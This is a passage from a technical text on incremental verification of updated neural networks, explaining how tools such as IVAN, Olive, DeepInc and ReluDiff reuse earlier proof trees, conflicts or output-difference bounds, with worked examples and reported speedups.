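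Verification time depends on how many bounds the verifier computes. A fresh run computes one for every node of its final tree. A run that starts from an old tree computes one for each of that tree's leaves and one for each node it adds. Each split produces two children, so a tree with 345 nodes has 173 leaves and 172 internal nodes. The internal nodes are those where the old run failed to prove the property. If the new network needs exactly the same tree, reuse skips those 172 failed attempts and saves almost half the work.

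If the new network is much easier to verify, reusing the old tree takes longer than starting fresh. For example, if a fresh run would need only 11 nodes, IVAN would still have to compute bounds at all 173 old leaves, unless it removed some of them first.

### Two updates of the small network

The original small network, y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) for x in [−1, 1], has a tree with a root and two leaves. Suppose an update changes both output weights from −1 to −1.1. In the leaf with x ≥ 0, the second neuron is 0 and the first is at most 1, so y ≥ 1.5 − 1.1 = 0.4. The other leaf gives the same bound by symmetry. Both leaves pass, so reusing the tree takes two bound computations in total. A fresh run would take three, because it would first compute y ≥ −0.7 at the root and then split.

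Suppose an update instead adds a bias of 0.2 to both hidden neurons, so that h1 = ReLU(x + 0.2) and h2 = ReLU(−x + 0.2). Neuron 1 then changes from inactive to active at x = −0.2, so the old split divides the inputs at a new point.

| Case | Range of x | h1 | h2 | Proved about y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old leaf, neuron 1 inactive | [−1, −0.2) | [0, 0] | [0.4, 1.2] | y ≥ 0.3 |
| Old leaf, neuron 1 active | [−0.2, 1] | [0, 1.2] | [0, 0.4] | y ≥ −0.1, undecided |
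| New leaf, neuron 2 also active | [−0.2, 0.2] | [0, 0.4] | [0, 0.4] | y ≥ 0.7 |
| New leaf, neuron 2 inactive | (0.2, 1] | [0.4, 1.2] | [0, 0] | y ≥ 0.3 |

One old leaf passes, and the other needs a further split on neuron 2. Reusing the tree therefore takes four bound computations. A fresh run would take five, because it would also compute a bound of −0.9 at the root.

### Measuring which splits helped

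A verifier chooses each split with a heuristic, a quick formula that estimates how much splitting each neuron would help, but these estimates are often poor. The lower bounds computed while verifying the old network show how much each split actually helped, and IVAN uses them to choose better splits for the new network. Ugare and colleagues call this technique reorder.

Let LB(n) be the lower bound that the old run proved at node n. If the run split neuron r there, producing children n₁ and n₂, the improvement is

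I(n, r) = min(LB(n₁) − LB(n), LB(n₂) − LB(n)).

The formula takes the smaller gain because the verifier has to prove both children. A split that settles one side and leaves the other as hard as before has achieved little. The observed effectiveness H_obs(r) is the average improvement over all nodes where the old run split r. IVAN combines it with the verifier's own estimate H:

H_new(n, r) = α · H(n, r) + (1 − α) · (H_obs(r) − θ).

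The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the original estimate. The second term raises a neuron's score if its observed effectiveness is above the threshold θ and lowers the score if it is below.

To see this at work, add a third neuron, ReLU(x − 0.9), to the original small network and give it an output weight of 0. Splitting on it is a poor choice, but suppose the heuristic picks it first. The old run then builds this tree:

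| Node | Range of x | Proved about y | What the verifier does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | [−1, 1] | y ≥ −0.5 | splits neuron 3 |
| A | [0.9, 1] | y ≥ 0.5 | stops |
| B | [−1, 0.9) | y ≥ −0.4 | splits neuron 1 |
| B1 | [0, 0.9) | y ≥ 0.6 | stops |
| B2 | [−1, 0) | y ≥ 0.5 | stops |

Splitting neuron 3 raised the bound by 1 in A but only by 0.1 in B, so its improvement is 0.1. Splitting neuron 1 at B raised the bound by 1 and 0.9, so its improvement is 0.9. Say the original heuristic had scored neuron 3 at 0.6 and neuron 1 at 0.5. With α = 0.25 and θ = 0.2, the new scores are

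neuron 3: 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × (0.1 − 0.2) = 0.075

neuron 1: 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.65.

If an update then changes the output weights of neurons 1 and 2 to −1.1, reorder starts at the root, splits neuron 1 first and finishes after three bound computations. A fresh run with the old heuristic would take five.

### Pruning poor splits from the tree

IVAN cannot easily start from the old tree and also choose better splits. The old tree already contains the poor splits, so a better heuristic can affect only the splits that IVAN adds below the leaves. Restarting from the root would let the heuristic choose every split, but IVAN would then repeat the failed attempts that the old tree lets it skip.

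IVAN edits the old tree before reusing it. Working down from the root, it removes each split whose improvement was below θ, attaches the subtree under one of the two children to the parent, and discards the other subtree. It keeps the child whose bound was closer to the parent's, on the expectation that the undivided problem will need the same later splits.

In the example, the split on neuron 3 had an improvement of 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2. Node B's bound of −0.4 is closer to the root's −0.5 than node A's bound of 0.5 is, so IVAN keeps B's subtree. The pruned tree splits on neuron 1 at the root and has two leaves.

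When IVAN discards A, the remaining leaves still cover every input. Leaf B1 no longer assumes that x is below 0.9, so it widens from [0, 0.9) to [0, 1] and includes the inputs that A covered. The pruned tree is still a tree over the same neurons, so the lemma still applies. After the update to −1.1, both leaves give y ≥ 0.4, and IVAN needs two bound computations. Reuse without pruning would need three, one each for A, B1 and B2.

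Wider leaves are also harder to prove, so pruning can add work instead of saving it. If IVAN can't prove a widened leaf, it has to split it again, this time with the new heuristic.

Ugare and colleagues illustrate the techniques on a network with four hidden neurons. Verifying the updated version takes nine bound computations from scratch, five with either the old tree or reorder, and three with the pruned tree. The complete tool starts from the pruned tree and uses the new heuristic for any further splits.

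### A guarantee for updates to the last layer

The theorem about updates to the last layer, given earlier for a property of a single output, also covers properties that combine several outputs. Write the property as C · y ≥ 0, where y is the list of outputs and C is a list of constants. Let m be the margin that the old tree proves, and let η be the greatest Euclidean length that the last hidden layer's list of outputs can have, according to the bounds in the tree. The old tree also proves the property for the new network if the size of the change is at most

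δ = m / (‖C‖ × η).

As in the earlier bound on output change, the outputs move by at most δ × η, so C · y can't fall by more than ‖C‖ × δ × η, which equals the margin.

For the original small network, m is 0.5 and both ‖C‖ and η are 1, which gives the limit of 0.5 calculated earlier. The update that changed both output weights by 0.1 has a size of √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14, which is well within this limit. In a classifier, C usually contains 1 for the correct class and −1 for a rival, so ‖C‖ is about 1.41 and the limit is smaller for the same margin.

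The theorem also shows that a tree that failed to prove the property for the old network will still fail after a small enough change. In the small network, the root alone failed with a bound of −0.5, and its box allows both neurons to equal 1, so η is √2. For changes smaller than 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35, a fresh run can't succeed at the root and has to compute all three bounds, so reuse is exactly 1.5 times as fast. In general, the guaranteed speedup is the number of nodes divided by the number of leaves, which is always less than 2.

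This guarantee doesn't apply to most of what happens in practice. It doesn't cover changes to hidden layers, such as the added biases above, or to the output biases, nor does it cover reorder or pruning, which produce most of IVAN's measured gains. Because it allows for the worst possible direction of change, it also excludes many harmless updates.

### Results on quantized networks

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on local robustness for two digit classifiers and three photograph classifiers, with 512 to 9,508 neurons. They rounded each network's weights to 16-bit and 8-bit integers and verified 56 to 100 properties per version. IVAN and the baseline used the same original heuristic and the same bounding method, which encloses each unstable ReLU in a triangle and solves a linear program. The table gives the baseline's total time divided by IVAN's for the properties the baseline could solve.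 The last column counts the properties that only IVAN solved within the time limit.

| Network | Bits | Old tree only | Reorder only | Full IVAN | Extra solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 16 | 2.51 | 2.71 | 4.43 | 0 |
| | 8 | 1.07 | 1.64 | 2.02 | 0 |
| Digits, convolutional | 16 | 1.62 | 2.15 | 3.09 | 2 |
| | 8 | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.71 | 4 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 16 | 1.02 | 1.57 | 2.52 | 2 |
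| | 8 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.78 | 0 |
| Photographs, wide | 16 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.87 | 2 |
| | 8 | 0.75 | 1.62 | 1.53 | 2 |
| Photographs, deep | 16 | 1.64 | 2.29 | 3.21 | 0 |
| | 8 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1 |

The paper reports a geometric mean speedup of 2.4 times for these classifiers, but the table's ten figures for the full tool have a geometric mean of about 2.2, with 2.9 for 16-bit weights and 1.6 for 8-bit weights. Coarser rounding makes the new network's tree less like the old one, so reusing the old tree loses the most benefit. Tree reuse alone made verification slower on the wide photograph classifier with 8-bit weights.

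Reorder alone beat reusing the old tree alone in nine of the ten rows, although it starts the search from the root and skips none of it. Knowing which neurons were worth splitting apparently helped more than having the splits already in place. Combining the two also beat both individual techniques in nine rows.

One figure for the old tree, 2.51, exceeds the limit of 2 that the theorem implies. That limit assumes that a fresh run on the new network would build the same tree. If rounding makes the heuristic choose worse splits, the fresh run builds a larger tree and reuse saves more.

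The gains come from a small number of hard properties. In about nine out of ten cases that the baseline solved, the old tree had at most five nodes, and IVAN had almost nothing to improve. For the fully connected digit classifier with 16-bit weights, 86 such cases took 19.1 seconds with the baseline and 18.1 with IVAN. Twelve harder cases took 160.4 seconds with the baseline and 22.8 with IVAN. The largest speedup, 43 times, came from one property in this group. The baseline built a tree of 345 nodes in 75.5 seconds, while IVAN finished in 1.7 seconds after pruning the tree to 14 leaves.

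Across the ten rows, the baseline solved only 64 hard cases, including one for each version of the convolutional photograph classifier. The individual speedups in the table are therefore rough estimates, especially for the photograph classifiers. Better evidence for IVAN is that the speedups consistently favor it and that it solved 13 properties the baseline did not. IVAN never ran out of time on a property that the baseline proved.

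IVAN also needs values for α and θ, which Ugare and colleagues chose with an automatic tuning program. On the fully connected digit classifier with 16-bit weights, reorder alone worked best with α = 0.25 and θ = 0.01. It gave no speedup with θ = 0, where poor splits carry no penalty. The full tool was less sensitive and still ran about 2.5 times as fast as the baseline with θ = 0. Sensitivity to these values matters because a developer with one update to verify may not have time to tune them.

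IVAN did better on the ACAS Xu networks, with a geometric mean speedup of 3.8 times. These networks have only a few inputs, so the baseline verifier, RefineZono, splits the input range instead of neurons. IVAN stores these splits in a tree in the same way. In total time, IVAN was 9.5 times as fast as the baseline for 16-bit weights and 3.1 times as fast for 8-bit weights. For the 16-bit networks, verification from scratch needed trees of 285 nodes on average, and IVAN cut the total time for cases with more than five nodes from 305 to 32 seconds.

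Cuts in the input range also keep their meaning when the network's neurons are reordered, an advantage the experiments didn't test. A leaf such as "x between 0 and 0.5" doesn't refer to any neuron, so it means the same thing even in a network with a different architecture. The cuts might still be in unhelpful places for the new network.

### Warm-starting an optimization solver

General-purpose optimization solvers have their own way of reusing earlier work, called warm-starting. A verifier can write a ReLU network as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a variable that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise, and the solver looks for the lowest possible output. Commercial solvers such as Gurobi also use branch and bound to solve these problems.

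Ugare and colleagues tried warm-starting Gurobi after an update and found an insignificant speedup. A warm start usually supplies a good solution from the previous problem, which lets the solver skip branches that can't beat it. This probably helps little when a property holds, because the hard part is then proving that no input gives a negative output. In the small network with output weights of −1.1, the old solution x = 1 gives y = 0.4, which shows that the minimum is at most 0.4, but the proof has to show that it is at least 0.

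Gurobi also accepts hints about the likely values of variables, which influence the order of the search. *Robust Extensible Bin Packing and Revisiting a Convex Knapsack Problem* (2025) compared both options, neither of which carries over the old search tree, on a series of related packing problems. Either could help on the hardest instances, but the effect on easy ones was less clear.

Solvers for control problems reuse search trees. A controller for a machine with on-off decisions may have to solve a mixed-integer program at every time step, and each program closely resembles the last. *Warm Start of Mixed-Integer Programs for Model Predictive Control of Hybrid Systems* (2019) drops the leaves that conflict with the decision the controller has just carried out and uses the rest as the starting cases for the next step. IVAN can't drop leaves this way because updating the weights doesn't rule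 out any inputs.

*Tailored Presolve Techniques in Branch-and-Bound Method for Fast Mixed-Integer Optimal Control Applications* (2022) comes closer to IVAN's pruning and reordering. Its solver carries part of the old tree forward, removes unnecessary splits and can reorder the rest using scores from earlier branching. It first solves a simplified version of the new problem at the root, in which the on-off variables may take fractional values, then removes the split on any variable that still comes out as a whole number. IVAN prunes using only the old network's bounds, so it can't detect splits that the update has made unnecessary.

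IVAN's idea also works when the network stays the same and the query changes. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) identifies which input features matter for a prediction by running a series of robustness queries, each about a slightly different set of features. It stores the search tree's leaves from one query and starts the next query from them.

### How much change the tree tolerates

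*Toward Continuous Verification of DNNs* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) lists fine-tuning, quantization and pruning as targets for incremental verification. But IVAN's main experiments used only quantized networks, in which each weight changes by a limited amount. To test larger changes, Ugare and colleagues randomly changed every weight by 2%, 5% or 10% and verified 100 properties for each version. The figures below are average speedups over the baseline.

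| Network | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wide | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deep | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

At 2%, IVAN still sped up verification on every network. At 5%, only the fully connected digit classifier kept a substantial speedup, and the convolutional one took almost twice as long to verify as it did without reuse. At 10%, reuse slowed verification on four of the five networks. The old tree no longer resembled a good tree for the new network, so IVAN started from poor splits.

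Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2% change alters a network more than quantization, pruning or fine-tuning do in practice, which would make the table reassuring. But the experiment doesn't include a fine-tuned network, and random changes are a poor substitute for one. Random changes to many weights partly cancel out when a neuron adds up its inputs, while training moves the weights together to reduce the error. So a fine-tuned network could behave quite differently from the original even if each weight had moved by less than 2%.

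Results from another group also cast doubt on the claim. In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared IVAN with their own tool, Olive, which the next section covers. They used 15 quantized or pruned networks and chose properties that needed large trees, mostly with 100 to 500 nodes. IVAN was 1.59 to 3.59 times as fast as plain branch and bound, which supports the original results. It was also faster than α,β-CROWN on 14 of the 15 networks, but that comparison ran on CPUs, and α,β-CROWN is designed to use GPUs.

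They then pruned two photograph classifiers more heavily:

| Weights set to zero | First classifier: IVAN's speedup | Deeper classifier: IVAN's speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| 1% | 1.73 | 1.78 |
| 3% | 1.69 | 1.84 |
| 7% | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 12% | 0.02 | 0.03 |

With 3% of the weights pruned, IVAN was clearly faster than a fresh run, but it took 8 to 14 times as long at 7% and 30 to 50 times as long at 12%. Pruning 7% of the weights, a common form of compression, therefore hurt IVAN's performance far more than random changes of 10% had in the earlier test, although the two groups verified different properties.

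A slowdown of this size is possible if the pruned network is much easier to settle than the original. A tree with 100 to 500 nodes has roughly 50 to 250 leaves. If a fresh run takes only a few bound computations, IVAN can take dozens of times as long because it works through leaves that are unnecessary for the new network. IVAN starts at the leaves, but trying the root first would settle the easiest of these cases and add only one bound computation to the others.

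Reuse also stops helping at different points for different networks. After Zhang and colleagues pruned 12% of the weights in two fully connected digit classifiers, IVAN was still 2.31 and 2.92 times as fast as plain branch and bound.

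## Reusing counterexample hints and learned conflicts

IVAN has to check every leaf of the old tree before it can report that a property holds. But if the update has made the property false, one real counterexample ends the search, so the order in which the verifier visits the leaves affects how soon it finishes. Zhang and colleagues designed Olive to choose this order using the old network's proof tree.

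### Where a counterexample is most likely

Olive ranks the old leaves by two numbers. The first is the lower bound that the old run proved at the leaf. If this bound is barely above zero, a small update could push some output below zero. The second is the leaf's depth, the number of splits above it. A deep leaf has fewer unstable neurons and therefore tighter bounds, so any candidate counterexample that the bounding method produces there is more likely to be real.

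One leaf ranks above another if it is deeper and its bound is no higher, or if it is equally deep and its bound is lower. This rule leaves many pairs unranked because extra splits tend to raise the bound, so deeper leaves often have higher bounds. The greedy variant of Olive compares depth first and uses the bound only to break ties.

The previous section's tree with a poor first split, on neuron 3 = ReLU(x − 0.9), shows how this can help or fail:

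| Leaf | Range of x | Depth | Old bound | Greedy order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | [−1, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | first |
| B1 | [0, 0.9) | 2 | 0.6 | second |
| A | [0.9, 1] | 1 | 0.5 | third |

Suppose an update changes neuron 2's output weight from −1 to −1.6. Then x = −1 gives y = −0.1, and Olive finds this counterexample in the first leaf it checks. If the update changes neuron 1's output weight to −1.6 instead, all violations have x above 0.9375 and lie in leaf A, which Olive checks last.

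The greedy variant can also stay in one branch for a long time while the counterexample is elsewhere. When it can't decide a leaf, it splits the leaf into two cases, and because these are deeper, it usually checks them next. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the greedy variant needs six bound computations to find a counterexample that their balanced variant finds in four.

The balanced variant borrows a rule for gamblers who face a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each old leaf that Olive has opened is a machine, and Olive next explores the one with the highest score:

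score = R + c · √(2 ln N / n).

N is the number of nodes explored so far under all the opened leaves, n is the number under this leaf, and c is a constant, 0.2 in the main experiments. The reward R is higher for deeper nodes and for lower bounds, which Olive now computes with the new weights. Suppose Olive has explored 20 nodes, 15 of them under a leaf with a reward of 0.5 and two under a leaf with a reward of 0.4. The scores are about 0.63 and 0.75, so Olive explores the second, less-explored leaf next.

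Both variants prove every old leaf with the new weights before reporting that a property holds, so a bad ranking can delay the answer but can't make it wrong.

### Olive's results

Zhang and colleagues tested Olive on 1,445 local robustness problems from 15 updated versions of five image classifiers, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. To update the two digit classifiers, they rounded the weights to eight bits or pruned 7% or 12% of the weights. For the three photograph classifiers, they pruned 0.1%, 1% or 3%. None of the updates involved fine-tuning or retraining.

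The table gives average speedups over plain branch and bound for nine of the 15 versions. The last column shows how many problems IVAN, greedy and balanced, in that order, each solved that plain branch and bound didn't.

| Network | Update | IVAN | Greedy | Balanced | Extra solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers | 8 bits | 3.59 | 3.28 | 2.51 | 8, 5, 3 |
| | 7% pruned | 1.60 | 1.75 | 1.73 | 13, 10, 11 |
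| | 12% pruned | 2.31 | 34.89 | 35.98 | 0, 1, 4 |
| Digits, 4 layers | 8 bits | 1.78 | 2.15 | 2.14 | 4, 5, 6 |
| | 7% pruned | 1.59 | 2.16 | 2.18 | 4, 2, 3 |
| | 12% pruned | 2.92 | 14.74 | 14.99 | 2, 3, 23 |
| Photographs, base | 1% pruned | 1.79 | 2.37 | 2.33 | 17, 12, 7 |
| Photographs, deep | 1% pruned | 1.92 | 3.14 | 3.18 | 7, 5, 3 |
| Photographs, wide | 1% pruned | 1.74 | 7.51 | 7.34 | 1, 1, 2 |

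Both variants had higher average speedups than IVAN on 14 of the 15 versions. (For 3% pruning, the paper prints the same figures for the deep and wide photograph classifiers under all three tools, which looks like a copying error.) The gain came from problems in which the updated network violated the property. When the property held, Olive took about as long as IVAN, since both have to check every old leaf. The very large speedups at 12% pruning probably mean that pruning had made many properties false.

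Olive compares less well with IVAN on extra problems solved. Across all 15 versions, IVAN solved 105 problems that plain branch and bound didn't, while Olive's greedy variant solved 78 and its balanced variant solved 85. IVAN led both variants on ten versions, and 23 of the balanced variant's 85 came from a single version. Olive was usually faster on average, but a developer who mainly wants to solve the hardest problems might do better with IVAN.

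The two variants performed similarly, so the extra exploration seldom mattered for these small updates. In a separate test on 375 problems, Zhang and colleagues changed the balanced variant's settings one at a time. The variant was 5.33 times as fast as IVAN with the reward based on depth alone and 7.67 times as fast with the reward based on the bound alone. This suggests that the bound is the better guide, but the listed settings don't match the paper's formula for the reward. Under that formula, the two labels would be swapped.

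Ranking the leaves doesn't help when the old tree is a poor starting point. On the two photograph classifiers with 7% or 12% of their weights pruned, both variants were exactly as slow as IVAN.

### Learned conflicts on an unchanged network

A ranking only helps the verifier choose where to look, but a learned conflict lets it skip part of the search, because the conflict records that no violating input can produce a certain combination of active and inactive neurons. Elsaleh and colleagues extended the verifier Marabou to reuse conflicts between queries on the same network.

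Whenever Marabou rules out a branch, the extension stores the neuron assumptions that define it as a conflict. A narrower query on the same network can reuse this conflict, because any violation of the new query is also a violation of the old one.

The extension passes the inherited conflicts to a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all be met. Suppose an earlier query showed that neuron 4 can't be active while neuron 7 is inactive. If the current branch assumes that combination, the verifier can drop the branch. If the branch assumes only that neuron 4 is active, the solver infers that neuron 7 is active too, which removes one unstable neuron and tightens the bounds.

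Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on three tasks:

- **Finding the robustness radius.** The verifier tries different distances from an image to find how far its pixels can move before the label changes. A query about a small distance can inherit conflicts from any earlier query about a larger one. On 1,000 digit images, reuse cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.35 times. It also raised the number of images finished within the time limit from 160 to 185.
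- **Splitting the input set.** If a query times out, the verifier cuts its input set in half and tries each half, which inherits all conflicts found so far. The queries came from training a network that certifies the safety of a spacecraft docking controller. On the 491 queries that needed splitting, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speedup of 1.92 times.
- **Explaining a prediction.** The verifier looks for a small set of pixels in a traffic sign image that is enough to fix the label. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any conflicts to reuse. Within the same time budget, the average explanation shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, so reuse made little difference to the final result.

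Conflicts took effect only 1.7 times on average per docking task. But dropping a branch near the top of the tree also removes everything below it, so a few uses can save a lot of time. Shorter conflicts would apply to more branches, but Elsaleh and colleagues store every assumption on the path to a dead end, including unnecessary ones, because finding the shortest version takes extra computation.

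### When the next query is wider

Conflicts don't help when the next query covers more inputs than the last. In the original small network, y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the proof for x in [−1, 1] shows that no violation occurs with neuron 1 active. If the input range grows to [−1, 2], then x = 2 activates neuron 1 and gives y = −0.5. A verifier that kept the conflict would miss this violation, while one that kept only the split on neuron 1 would compute a bound of −0.5 in the active branch and find it.

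In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, the input set often grows from one query to the next. The paper's algorithm, FaVeX, sorts the features of an input, such as the pixels of an image, by whether changing them can change the label. It starts with every feature fixed and tries to free more of them. If the verifier proves that the label can't change when features 1 to 4 vary, the next query also lets feature 5 vary, which enlarges the input set. If the verifier finds a counterexample after feature 6 is freed, FaVeX fixes feature 6 again and tries feature 7, so neither the input set with feature 6 free nor the one with feature 7 free contains the other.

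FaVeX therefore reuses the leaves of earlier search trees as starting cases and computes new bounds for them. Together, the leaves cover every input, whether the new query is wider, narrower or otherwise different. The explanation procedure of Elsaleh and colleagues can pass on conflicts only after a query fails or times out, because it then fixes more pixels, which narrows the next query. After a query succeeds, the procedure moves on to other pixels, and the old conflicts may no longer apply.

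FaVeX also tests features in batches and uses a faster search for counterexamples. With all these techniques, it produced explanations for image classifiers with about 230,000 ReLUs.

### Why conflicts fail after an update

An update can make a conflict false even if the query stays the same. In the original small network, neurons 1 and 2 are never both active, because x and −x can't both be positive. A verifier could learn this conflict on the range [−1, 1] and reuse it on the narrower range [−0.1, 0.1].

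Now suppose an update adds a bias of 0.2 to both hidden neurons and lowers the output bias from 1.5 to 0.3. Both neurons are now active for every x between −0.2 and 0.2. Their outputs are x + 0.2 and −x + 0.2, which always add up to 0.4, so

y = 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1.

Every input in [−0.1, 0.1] violates the property. A verifier that kept the old conflict would skip the branch in which both neurons are active. The other three combinations contain no inputs in this range, so the verifier would rule them out too and report that the property holds. It would avoid this error only if it happened to run the network on an actual input first.

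Elsaleh and colleagues' proof that reuse is sound covers only queries on the same network. They show that any violating input for the new query would also have violated the old one. This step fails even if the weights change only slightly, because the same input can then activate different neurons and produce a different output.

The verifier could keep a conflict after an update by proving it again with the new weights. When a property holds, each leaf of the proof tree amounts to a conflict, because no violation occurs under that leaf's assumptions. IVAN proves these conflicts again when it computes new bounds at the old leaves.

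### Rechecking the old contradictions

DeepInc, the solver by Yang and colleagues, also rechecks the old branches after an update, but it reuses more of each branch's proof. DeepInc builds on Marabou, which writes the network and the negated property as linear equations with a lower and an upper bound for each variable. Marabou repeatedly rewrites these equations to express a different set of variables in terms of the rest. It closes a branch when one equation can't be true within the bounds, as in the first leaf of the small network's tree, where y is at least 0.5 but a violation needs y < 0.

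Finding the right form of the equations can take many steps, and DeepInc skips them. It applies the old branch's assumptions to the updated network and uses ordinary elimination to solve the new equations for the same variables as in the old run. The equation that closed the branch now has different numbers, but DeepInc can identify it by the variable on its left side. It then tightens the bounds in that equation with linear programming and tests whether the contradiction remains.

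If the contradiction remains, the old branch is closed for the new network too. Otherwise, the branch still needs a proof or a counterexample.

Yang and colleagues consider the tightening of the bounds the key to making old proofs work again. Take the update from the previous section that adds a bias of 0.2 to both hidden neurons and leaves the output bias at 1.5. In the branch with neuron 1 active, where x lies in [−0.2, 1], interval bounds give only y ≥ −0.1, so the contradiction seems to be lost. Linear programming also uses the relation between the neurons. Here h1 equals x + 0.2, and the straight line that encloses neuron 2's ReLU from above gives h2 ≤ (1 − x)/3. Together they give

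y ≥ 1.5 − (x + 0.2) − (1 − x)/3,

which is lowest at x = 1, where it equals 0.3. The contradiction is back, and the branch needs no further split.

If the old run found a counterexample, DeepInc searches the same branch of the new network first and then nearby ones. It uses the old result as a hint about where to look, as Olive does with its ranking.

The DeepInc paper reports its largest speedups on properties that held both before and after the update, but its abstract cites them as evidence that DeepInc is good at finding counterexamples. A property that holds has no counterexamples, so the speedups can't show this, and one of the two statements may be a mistake. If the speedups did come from properties that held, they are evidence that rechecking old contradictions saves time.

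The method requires the architecture to stay the same, so that each old neuron has a counterpart, and it works best when the weights change little.

Yang and colleagues also use DeepInc when repairing networks. Their procedure changes the weights to correct a violated property, then runs DeepInc to check whether the repair worked. It limits how fast the weights can change so that other properties are likely to still hold. This also keeps the update small, which suits DeepInc.

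### Advice and facts

Whether a verifier can safely keep stored information depends on how it uses that information. Some of it guides the search, such as which neuron to split or which leaf to check first. The rest is facts that replace part of the proof.

| Stored from the old run | Use | If it is wrong for the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Splits | advice | the tree is larger than necessary |
| Ranking of leaves | advice | the verifier finds a counterexample later |
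| Old counterexample | advice | the verifier searches the wrong branch first |
| Bounds on neurons | fact | a false proof is possible |
| Learned conflicts | fact | a false proof is possible |
| Contradiction in a branch | fact | a false proof is possible |

A bad hint can waste a lot of time, as it did for IVAN and Olive on the heavily pruned photograph classifiers, but it can't make the verdict wrong. The verifier can therefore use hints without measuring how much the weights have changed. But it has to prove a stored fact again with the new weights before relying on it, so reusing the fact saves time only if checking it takes less work than finding it from scratch.

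Learned conflicts can guide the search as well as prune it. Elsaleh and colleagues suggest that a verifier could split first on the neurons that appear most often in its conflicts. They propose this for queries on a single network, but it would also be sound after the network is updated, because the verifier would use the old conflicts only to choose its splits.

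## Bounding the difference between the old and the new network

IVAN, Olive and DeepInc all recheck the cases from the old search with the new weights. A verifier can instead reuse only the margin that the old search produced. The property still holds if the new network's output never falls below the old network's by more than this margin for any input in the specification.

Bounding the difference between the two networks' outputs is the closest neural counterpart of regression verification, which extends a property from an old program to a new one by proving that both return the same outputs. An updated network almost never returns exactly the same outputs as the old one, so the verifier instead proves that the outputs are close. The norm-based bound on output change also limits how far the outputs can differ, but it assumes the worst case in every layer. The tools below track the actual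 difference between the two networks layer by layer.

### Why subtracting two output ranges fails

Bounding each network's output separately and subtracting one range from the other gives loose bounds on the difference, even for a single neuron. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and an update changes a neuron from ReLU(2x) to ReLU(2.1x). The old neuron's outputs lie in [0, 2] and the new one's in [0, 2.1], so subtracting the old range from the new one gives a difference between −2 and 2.1. A difference of −2 would require the old neuron to output 2 while the new one outputs 0, which can't happen because both receive the same x. The true difference lies between 0 and 0.1.

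In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) tested two existing verifiers on a network made by joining two identical copies of a smaller one. The joined network outputs the difference between the copies, which is always 0. ReluVal timed out after several hours without proving that the difference was small, and DeepPoly, which uses sloping bounds, could not prove it either. The paper's own tool, also called ReluDiff, proved it in less than a second.

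### How ReluDiff tracks the difference

ReluDiff computes a range for every neuron in each network, as ordinary bound propagation does. Alongside these, it computes a range for the difference between the two networks at each neuron:

1. **Pair the neurons.** Each neuron in the old network is matched by position with one in the new network. At the input, every difference is 0.
2. **Pass the difference through the weights.** If a neuron's output changes from h to h′ and the weight on it changes from w to w′, the contribution to the next layer changes by w′h′ − wh = w′(h′ − h) + (w′ − w)h. The term with h′ − h carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the term with w′ − w adds what the update changed in this layer.
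3. **Pass the difference through ReLU.** The result depends on whether each neuron of the pair is active, inactive or unstable.
4. **Check the output.** If the difference stays within a chosen tolerance, the proof is complete. Otherwise, ReluDiff tests some sample inputs for a violation, then splits the input range and starts again on each part.

The third step has nine cases. In the table, z is the old neuron's input, z′ is the new neuron's input, and d is z′ − z.

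| Old neuron | New neuron | Difference after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 |
| active | active | d |
| inactive | active | z′ |
| active | inactive | −z |
| inactive | unstable | from 0 to the largest z′ |
| unstable | inactive | from minus the largest z to 0 |
| active | unstable | the larger of d and −z |
| unstable | active | the smaller of d and z′ |
| unstable | unstable | the range of d, extended to include 0, but no lower than minus the largest z and no higher than the largest z′ |

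For the change from 2x to 2.1x, d is 0.1x, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. Both neurons are unstable, so the difference after ReLU stays in [−0.1, 0.1]. This is slightly wider than the true range but about 20 times narrower than the range obtained by subtracting the two output ranges. The algorithm as printed uses a looser upper limit for this case and would give [−0.1, 2.1]. The tighter limit is in a footnote, and Paulsen and colleagues had not yet proved it when they submitted the paper.

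Now take the small network, y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) for x in [−1, 1], and change neuron 1's input weight from 1 to 1.2 and its output weight from −1 to −1.1. The difference at neuron 1 is 0.2x before ReLU, so it lies in [−0.2, 0.2] before and after. Neuron 2 hasn't changed. The difference at the output is

−1.1 × [−0.2, 0.2] + (−0.1) × [0, 1] = [−0.32, 0.22].

The old tree proved y ≥ 0.5, and retraining lowers y by at most 0.32, so the new network has y ≥ 0.18, which is its true minimum. Subtracting separate interval bounds on the two outputs would allow y to fall by 2.32, far more than the margin. Bounding the difference requires no splits, although the old proof had to split on neuron 1.

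The norm-based bound is also 0.32, but it limits only the size of the change in y, not its direction. It was therefore too large to show that changing neuron 1's output weight from −1 to −0.4 is harmless. For that change, ReluDiff's rule puts the difference in 0.6 × [0, 1] = [0, 0.6], so y cannot decrease and the verdict carries over.

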